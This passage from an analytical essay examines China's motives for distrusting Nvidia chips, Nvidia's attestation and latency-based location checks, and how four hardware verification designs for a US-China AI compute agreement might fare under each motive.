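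Concern about depending on American chips explains the episode at least as well as industrial policy does. In 2025 Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, took a 15 per cent share of the revenue and then offered a better chip on new terms. A Chinese company that relied on Nvidia's chips that year would have had to worry about each decision. Approving H200s slowly instead of banning them lets China use some while its own chipmakers catch up. It also fits Xi's 2016 argument that Chinese products will improve only if people use them.

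The espionage explanation is harder to reconcile with the companies that were waiting to buy. One of those with American approval, Shanghai Jiatang, grew out of a state-owned chipmaker whose parent has developed cryptography for the Chinese military. Another, Zhejiang Yindun, has ties to a cloud company that serves a satellite programme run by a provincial defence bureau. An American licence doesn't imply Chinese approval, and these companies may never have received a chip. But they apparently wanted the H200 even though they have closer links than most buyers to people who understand hardware espionage.

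### Was the accusation a bargaining move?

The timing of China's summons to Nvidia suggests that it was meant as leverage in trade talks with the United States. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after the two countries held talks in Stockholm. A summons is a convenient threat because it is easy to issue and an official can drop it without repealing a rule. China's market regulator was already investigating Nvidia under the antimonopoly law, so the summons added to existing pressure on the company.

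China's pressure gave Nvidia a commercial reason to oppose chip tracking in Washington, and this narrower aim, rather than trade, may have been its purpose. Within weeks, Nvidia was publicly arguing against kill switches, addressing American policymakers as much as Chinese customers, though it also had its own reasons to oppose kill switches. The pressure didn't stop the Chip Security Act.

A desire for bargaining power explains the summons better than it explains what followed. If the accusation was meant to win better chips, it succeeded in December 2025, and China should then have bought them. China may have been holding out for more, such as Nvidia's newest chips or an end to export controls, but this is hard to test because the same could be said after any concession. It is easier to believe that officials had real doubts about American chips and chose a useful moment to voice them.

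### State-backed buyers wanted the chips anyway

While Beijing discouraged purchases, many Chinese organisations kept planning data centres around Nvidia's hardware. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to restricted Nvidia processors, including the H100 and H200, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The organisations behind them included local government ventures, state-owned engineering groups and universities.

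The total overstates the trade in chips because it includes buildings and power systems, and counts plans and signed contracts along with finished installations. Some of the H200s could also be legal, because Washington began licensing them. Even so, the documents show that publicly funded buyers were willing to name Nvidia in official paperwork.

In a smaller case in October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips inside the network of China Telecom, one of the country's largest state-owned companies. The United States bars these chips from China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* adds that Lava couldn't establish where the chips physically were. They might have belonged to a customer. Nvidia didn't deny the finding but called smuggling insignificant, citing recent court cases in which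 less than 0.5% of controlled products had been diverted.

Perhaps these buyers were ignoring the central government. A province that has invested in a data centre wants customers for it, and the customers want fast chips that run the software they already have. The province doesn't benefit from Beijing's efforts to help Chinese chipmakers unless it owns a share in one. Enforcement of the Multi-Level Protection Scheme was also uneven.

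If so, the purchases are evidence of the buyers' priorities and reveal almost nothing about Beijing's. But China Telecom is a central state-owned company, not a local buyer, and central officials can read the same procurement notices as Reuters. They may have decided to tolerate purchases that Chinese suppliers couldn't yet replace. Punishment would suggest that the buyers had broken a rule Beijing cared about. If Beijing left them alone, especially in projects with state money, that would suggest the guidance always had an unwritten exception for organisations that needed the computing power.

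Either way, the purchases fit poorly with the espionage explanation. A smuggled chip reaches China through middlemen the buyer may not know, any of whom could have tampered with it or worked for a foreign agency. A government concerned mainly with espionage should worry more about such a chip than about one Nvidia delivered openly. Buying from a smuggler offers some protection, because an agency that wants to plant a device needs to know where the chip is going, but that protection is weak for a state-owned telecommunications company.

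### Nvidia's own location checks

Nvidia has since built a tool that resembles part of what the regulator described. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software for data centres, stressing that customers would install it themselves and that Nvidia's chips contained no hardware tracking or kill switches. The software, which became Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program called an agent on each server to send information about power, temperature, errors and configuration to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the agent's source code and says the agent can read data but can't change the machine's settings.

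The tool can also use attestation. Nvidia describes a check that runs every day or on demand:

1. The agent asks the processor for measurements of its current state.
2. The processor signs them, using a certificate on the device that traces back to Nvidia's own root of trust.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

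Nvidia therefore controls the chip's design, the certificates, the reference values and the service that checks the result. The owner can inspect the agent to see what the software sends, but this doesn't show whether the processor's reports are accurate or whether the processor is doing anything else.

For location, the service uses information from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The physics behind a delay check is simple. Suppose a computer in a known place sends a signal and gets the reply after a time $t$. If signals travel at speed $v$, the chip can be no farther away than

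$$d = \frac{vt}{2}$$

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Someone hiding a chip can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

CSET assessed such methods in *Tracking AI Chips* in September 2026. It estimates that they can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not to identify a building.

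The check must also confirm that the response comes from the real chip. Fleet Intelligence can attest Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not the previous one, Hopper, which includes the chips at the centre of the dispute with China (the H20, H100 and H200). Without a signature from the chip, a program on a server in Malaysia could in principle send the responses expected from an H100 that had been moved to Shenzhen.

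On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. They would use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalty for neoclouds that refuse.

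The requirement is aimed mainly at chips outside China that serve Chinese customers. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화*, interprets it as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from using third countries to get round export controls. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling, together with a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new American rule, effective from 19 November, also requires licences for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

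Chinese companies' use of data centres in South-east Asia is also hard to explain if Beijing's main concern is espionage. Their data and models sit on foreign chips in foreign buildings, where a Chinese root of trust can't protect them. A government that put secrecy first would have good reason to stop this, yet the strictest new limits came from Washington. The practice makes more sense if Beijing wants to reserve its home market for Chinese chipmakers without depriving its AI companies of computing power.

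Fleet Intelligence makes the regulator's fear of tracking more reasonable in hindsight. In August 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring software by saying that users consented to it. Fifteen months later it made consent a condition for one group of customers, so that the US government could check where their chips were. The software still isn't a back door, because customers know about it and install it themselves, and Nvidia says it can't control the machine. The regulator had accused the H20 of something more serious, and a later tool can't prove that accusation.

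Even open monitoring software can leak information. Lava found the B300s in China Telecom's network through another Nvidia monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, which outsiders can often reach over the internet, sometimes without a password. Fleet Intelligence draws on the same family of software. A Chinese security official could conclude that a foreign agency might map a state-owned company's AI hardware without a back door. Making the chips in China wouldn't prevent this if the operator left the monitoring page open.

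## What each explanation predicts for AI verification talks

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have begun an official dialogue on AI risks, but nothing they have announced for it concerns verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first exchange on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account in National Business Daily's *商务部* (2026). The ministry said follow-up work would stay within the trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reports.

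Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the two governments would speed up work on military crisis communications.

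It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, said the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but neither government appears to have announced a result. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. Bessent and He don't seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

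Before that summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, ways to keep human judgement in command, and alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September he had also mentioned runaway AI agents and non-state actors, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. The two governments can discuss all of these topics without letting each other inspect their data centres. Chips also came up around the summit, but as goods to restrict. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes.

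The closest thing to a new commitment concerns weapons. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Attestation would help only a little, because a signed report could show that a command system runs software that waits for an officer's approval, but not whether the officer considered the decision before approving it.

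Chinese officials and scholars have said more about the pace of AI than about verification. In September the foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against spreading panic (Guancha, 2026, *美财长*). At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

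Gong's proposal depends on developers reporting honestly and knowing what to report. At the same forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would give inspectors something to check, but inspectors would still need a method for checking it.

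Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In September 2024, a group including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin met Western colleagues in Venice and jointly called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by developers and by other states. The signatories had no authority to speak for the Chinese government.

### What the hardware would have to prove

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A modern AI chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second and might manage 40 per cent of that in practice. Breaking the limit would then take

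$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds},$$

or about 289 days on 10,000 chips. A violation needs a lot of hardware for a long time, so inspectors have a chance of noticing it.

Inspectors could use reports from the chips on location or workload. A location report combines a signature from the chip with the kind of timing check Nvidia has built. It helps inspectors count the chips in declared data centres, but the owner could still be training a forbidden model on those chips.

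A workload report has to connect a chip to a particular training run. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In outline:

1. While a chip trains a model, its firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps the training code, the data and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which declared run each one came from.
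4. They repeat short stretches of that run on a machine they trust, to confirm that the declared code and data really lead from one saved copy to the next.

A fingerprint that the developer can't match to a declared run suggests a secret run. This check works only if the chip records fingerprints accurately, so the root of trust has to verify the firmware that records them.

Back doors are a central obstacle because the inspectors fear that the chip's reports could be forged, while the host fears that the chip could leak data or be shut off remotely. Making the chip harder for its owner to inspect or modify makes reports harder to forge, but it also makes it harder for the owner to find a leak or a remote off switch.

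Recent designs try to get around this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an open-source processor that monitors the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Both sides could study the design, although they would still have to check that the factory followed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Because the layers are largely independent, a back door in the chip would not necessarily defeat the whole system.

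The four proposals below differ mainly in who controls the root of trust. The predictions assume that China already wants an agreement and is deciding only which device to allow. That is a large assumption given Gao's remarks. If it is wrong, China might refuse a device because it doesn't want limits on AI. Each prediction also considers only one motive. The most useful version of the view that the motives are mixed is Xi's doctrine that dependence on foreigners is itself a danger, because it leads to predictions of its own.

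### An American root with American keys

The simplest arrangement would extend Nvidia's current one. An American company would design the root of trust and hold the keys that certify it and sign its firmware, while the chip would run in a Chinese data centre.

If China's main fear is espionage, it would probably refuse to use an American company's chip for verification. Officials might tolerate one in an isolated commercial data centre that holds no secrets, but an agreement on frontier AI would apply to the data centres where China trains its most valuable models. Inspecting the chip before installation wouldn't remove the risk, because the company could later change how the chip behaves with an update.

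If China's motive is industrial policy, it would weigh the harm an American root of trust would do to Chinese companies against what China would get in return. In an imported Nvidia chip, the root takes no business from Chinese companies beyond what the import itself takes, so China might accept it in exchange for better chips than Washington now allows it to buy. In a Huawei chip, the same root would make Huawei depend on the United States, a competitor's home country, for a vital part, so China would probably refuse or ask for a great deal in return.

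If China's motive is state access, it has little reason to object to an American root of trust, unless that root also provides confidential computing, which could keep customers' data from the operator and therefore from the police.

The doctrine about dependence predicts that China would refuse even a flawless chip, because Washington could stop signing updates or withdraw the certificates, and every chip would then fail inspection through no fault of its owner. China might accept this control temporarily for imported chips that it plans to replace anyway.

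China's motives may matter less here than the number of American chips it uses. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips. If that continues, an American root of trust in imported chips will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. The United States would then have to persuade China to put an American part into Chinese chips, which most of the explanations predict China would refuse.

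### Two roots that must both sign

A second design puts an American and a Chinese root of trust in the same chip, and inspectors accept a report only if both roots have signed it. This protects the two countries against forgery but does much less against leaks.

Suppose an American inspector receives a report from a data centre near Beijing, signed by both a Chinese and an American root of trust. China could make its own root sign anything, so the inspector relies entirely on the American signature. The Chinese signature protects China, because without it Washington could invent a report of a violation. Forging a report that both governments would accept therefore requires control of both roots, although control of either one is enough to leak a secret.

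A chip built to leak data can hide it in the signature itself. Common schemes, including SM2, use a fresh random number for every signature, and the chip can choose that number so that the signature hides a few bits of data. In the late 1970s the American mathematician Gustavus Simmons noticed this danger in a scheme for letting the Soviet Union count American missiles without learning which silos held them, and ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among a thousand.

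If China's motive is fear of espionage, it should therefore reject the basic version. It might accept a version in which the Chinese root controls everything that leaves the chip and both roots use a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so that signatures can't carry hidden data. Data could still leak through radio signals or changes in power use.

The industrial explanation predicts that China would be enthusiastic about a symmetrical agreement, because every covered AI chip, including those in American data centres, would need a Chinese security component. WAPI would have created a similar requirement for wireless devices, and China gave it up only under heavy pressure. Chinese negotiators with this aim would argue about which companies supply the Chinese components and what they may charge.

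The state access explanation also predicts acceptance, because China could manage the keys in its half of the chip under its own rules. Reports about training runs contain little that the police couldn't get from the operator.

A government worried about dependence will care most about what happens when a signature is missing. If the chip stops working, Washington could shut down Chinese data centres by withholding signatures. China could accept a design in which a missing signature only triggers an inspection, because its data centres could keep running during a dispute.

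### An open design that both sides take apart

The two countries could instead publish a complete design, watch the factory that makes the chips, and take random samples apart to check them against the design. Open security chips built on RISC-V, a royalty-free instruction set, suggest that publishing a complete design is feasible. Checking that the chips match it resembles a problem Britain and Norway faced in arms control work that began in 2007. They jointly developed a device for checking nuclear warheads without revealing the warheads' design, and had to satisfy both the host and the inspector that nobody had tampered with the device.

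Random sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If a fraction $p$ of the chips are bad and inspectors examine $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a country declares a million chips and alters 10,000 of them, enough to break the training limit in 289 days. Then $p$ is one per cent, and a sample of 299 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided the laboratory can recognise it.

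Sampling protects the host less well, because a foreign agency that wanted to spy on one laboratory might need only ten bad chips in the million. The same sample would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one of them. China could improve its odds by assigning chips to buildings at random, so that the agency couldn't direct its ten chips to the target.

If China fears espionage, it should like this proposal best, because it opens the design, the factory and the firmware to inspection. Chinese officials would still want to approve every update and build some of their own testing equipment. If the United States offered all this and China refused, that would be strong evidence against the espionage explanation.

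If China's motive is industrial policy, its answer is negotiable. An open design earns no royalties, and any competent foreign company could make it. But Chinese companies could make it too, and a guaranteed order for a million devices is attractive. China would probably ask for a share of the manufacturing. Washington could agree without giving away its best technology, since a security chip doesn't need the most advanced production process.

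Under the state access explanation, whether China would refuse a verification chip depends on what the chip does. The explanation is often taken to predict refusal because a chip open to both sides couldn't hide a secret Chinese back door. But if the chip only signs reports, it holds no keys to anyone's files, and the police lose no access. If it also encrypts models and customers' data so that the operator can't read them, the police can no longer get that data by ordering the operator to hand it over. A government determined to keep its access would then refuse the chip or ask to hold a copy of the encryption key, much as the key management centres in China's 2010 certificate standard do.

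If the doctrine about dependence explains China's demand, we should expect China to accept a chip that a Chinese factory can produce without foreign help. China would also insist on the right to keep using the design after the agreement ended.

### Checking from outside the chip

Inspectors could also work without touching the AI chips, for example by putting separate monitors on the cables between servers. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, so measuring the amount of traffic, without reading the data, can show whether a group of servers could be taking part in a large training run. China's TPCM is already a separate component that monitors other parts of a server, although it does so for the server's owner.

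In another method, inspectors repeat parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Suppose the developer divides its run into 10,000 segments and the inspectors repeat 100 of them, chosen at random. If the developer has falsified five per cent of the segments, the inspectors have a chance of $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99 per cent, of catching at least one. For a run of $10^{26}$ operations, repeating that one per cent would occupy 1,000 chips for about 29 days.

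The trusted data centre also needs trustworthy chips, but far fewer of them. The two countries could put American and Chinese machines side by side in a sealed building, run each segment on both and investigate any difference. They would have to allow for small discrepancies, since different chips round numbers differently. Repeating declared work can't reveal undeclared runs, so inspectors would still need monitors or some other way to find hidden chips.

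If China's motive is fear of espionage, it could accept a simple monitor made from old, well-understood parts, especially if Chinese engineers built it and Americans inspected it. Repeating the work would be harder to accept, because the developer would have to bring its code, data and copies of its model into a building with foreigners in it. China would probably want that building on its own soil, and to let only a pass or fail result leave it. Model secrecy matters less for the many Chinese developers who publish their models, but they usually keep their data and training methods private.

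The industrial policy explanation predicts something similar for a different reason. This arrangement would keep foreign parts out of Chinese AI chips, and Chinese companies could sell the monitors. But the shared building would put Chinese AI developers' trade secrets at risk, so China might demand that American developers expose theirs on the same terms.

Neither method threatens state access, since the police can still approach the developer. Both also suit a government that fears dependence, because Chinese chips would keep working if the Americans withdrew their monitors.

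### Where the motive matters

The table summarises these predictions. It treats monitors and repeated work separately because China might accept one and refuse the other.

| Proposal | Fear of espionage | Building up industry | State access | Avoiding dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American root, American keys | Refuse | Trade for better imported chips; refuse in Chinese chips | Accept, unless it hides data from the operator | Refuse, or accept briefly on imports |
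| Two roots, both sign | Refuse, unless the Chinese root controls what leaves the chip | Accept readily | Accept | Accept if a missing signature can't stop the chip |
| Open design, random samples | Accept | Trade for a share of manufacturing | Accept for reports; refuse if it also hides data from the operator | Accept if China can make it alone |
| Separate monitors | Accept if simple and open to inspection | Accept, preferably with Chinese suppliers | Accept | Accept |
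| Repeating work in a trusted data centre | Resist, unless the site is sealed and probably in China | Trade for equal exposure of American developers | Accept | Accept |

Separate monitors do well under every explanation, so a negotiator could propose them without knowing why China wants its own roots of trust. The motive matters most for the design with two roots, which would be attractive to China if its motive is industrial policy but dangerous if it fears espionage. The motive also matters for the American root, which China is likely to accept only if the access explanation is right. Predictions for the open design differ sharply only if the chip does more than sign reports, which is a good reason to keep a verification chip separate from the one that protects customers' data.

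If each agency that writes China's rules has a veto, the strictest answer in each row decides the outcome, which allows a definite forecast even if the motives can't be separated. China would reject the American root and the basic version of the two-root design. It could accept separate monitors, and also an open chip that only signs reports, if Chinese factories made some of the chips. If leaders instead weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, a large enough gain for industry could lead them to accept the two-root design despite the security ministry's doubts.

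A negotiator could also learn about China's motive by changing an offer it had refused. A government afraid of back doors should care most about having its engineers inspect the factory, while one that wants sales should care most about a manufacturing contract. Officials who fear dependence would welcome a promise that chips would keep running after the agreement ended. If China accepted only when it could hold copies of encryption keys, state access would be the most likely motive. The results would be easier to interpret if the United States changed one term at a time, which negotiators rarely do.

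### From trade to arms control

Most of the evidence about China's motives comes from trade disputes and may not apply to verification talks. A Chinese ministry that distrusted a foreign laptop could buy something else, but a verification agreement would put a device in the data centres China most wants to protect, and officials couldn't quietly opt out.

Foreign companies would also be a weaker source of pressure on China. They pressed hard for access to its market, but few would lobby for foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Some American companies might lobby against inspections, since a symmetrical agreement would bring Chinese inspectors to their own data centres.

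Trade is a better guide to the current talks than it would otherwise be, because He Lifeng and Bessent also handle tariffs and export controls and could exchange a concession on verification for one on chips. Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade mechanism reduces the separation between trade and security officials that Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama saw as an obstacle to such bargains. But the arrangement may last only as long as the agenda is limited to incidents and testing. Once someone proposes a device for a data centre that does military work, the armed forces and the security ministry will presumably want a say.

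China's short record in arms control is a more direct comparison. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has let international inspectors visit declared sites, so it doesn't reject foreign inspection on principle. In the negotiations for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, China wanted on-site inspections to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's executive council, while the United States wanted a lower threshold. The two sides settled on 30 of the 51 members. China signed the treaty but hasn't ratified it, and the treaty has never come into force.

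The test-ban bargain looks a little like the trade disputes, in which China gave up particular requirements but kept the power to approve products. In both, Chinese negotiators cared about who would decide. An AI agreement might therefore stall over who can order an inspection or approve a firmware update, even after engineers had agreed on the chip's design. Agreeing on an algorithm should be much easier, because a device can support both SM2 and an American scheme, as TPM 2.0 does.

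Security talks can also stop for reasons unrelated to verification. In July 2024, China suspended arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. At the Shenzhen summit, China, the United States and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, but Washington hasn't published the document. If that dialogue turns to inspections, China's position will be better evidence than anything in the WAPI affair.

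### The same questions for Washington

The United States distrusts Chinese hardware at least as openly. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, the Chinese Commerce Ministry counts more than 20 measures against China by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, since Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025. The ministry, a party to the dispute, calls the measures an attempt to break up supply chains. American officials usually cite espionage as the reason for such restrictions, but what the restrictions cover could also be consistent with protecting American suppliers, so the American motive is hard to identify too.

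If the countries in the first proposal were reversed, no American administration would be likely to allow a Chinese root with Chinese keys in the data centres of OpenAI or Anthropic, whatever its motive. China's refusal of an American root would therefore show very little about China in particular.

A Chinese root in a Chinese data centre is the harder case for Washington, because China could certify a fake chip and have it report a small, legal training run. If the United States mainly fears being deceived, it has good reason to accept the open design or outside monitors, since both provide evidence that doesn't depend on Chinese keys. If it mainly wants to protect American chipmakers, it would prefer an agreement that counts only chips with American roots. That agreement would exclude Huawei's chips, which account for a growing share of the computing power it was supposed to limit.

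Washington also wants to keep computing power away from China, an aim that the four explanations of Chinese policy don't cover. This could obstruct a shared data centre, because putting 1,000 advanced American chips in China would require an exception to export controls that the Commerce Department tightened on 16 November. American negotiators could avoid this by putting the data centre in a third country, but Chinese officials who fear espionage would then have to send their developers' code abroad.

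Trump's position creates the same uncertainty as Gao's. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. If American negotiators turned down an open chip that both sides could inspect, Beijing would have to guess whether they distrusted the chip or didn't want the limit it was meant to verify.
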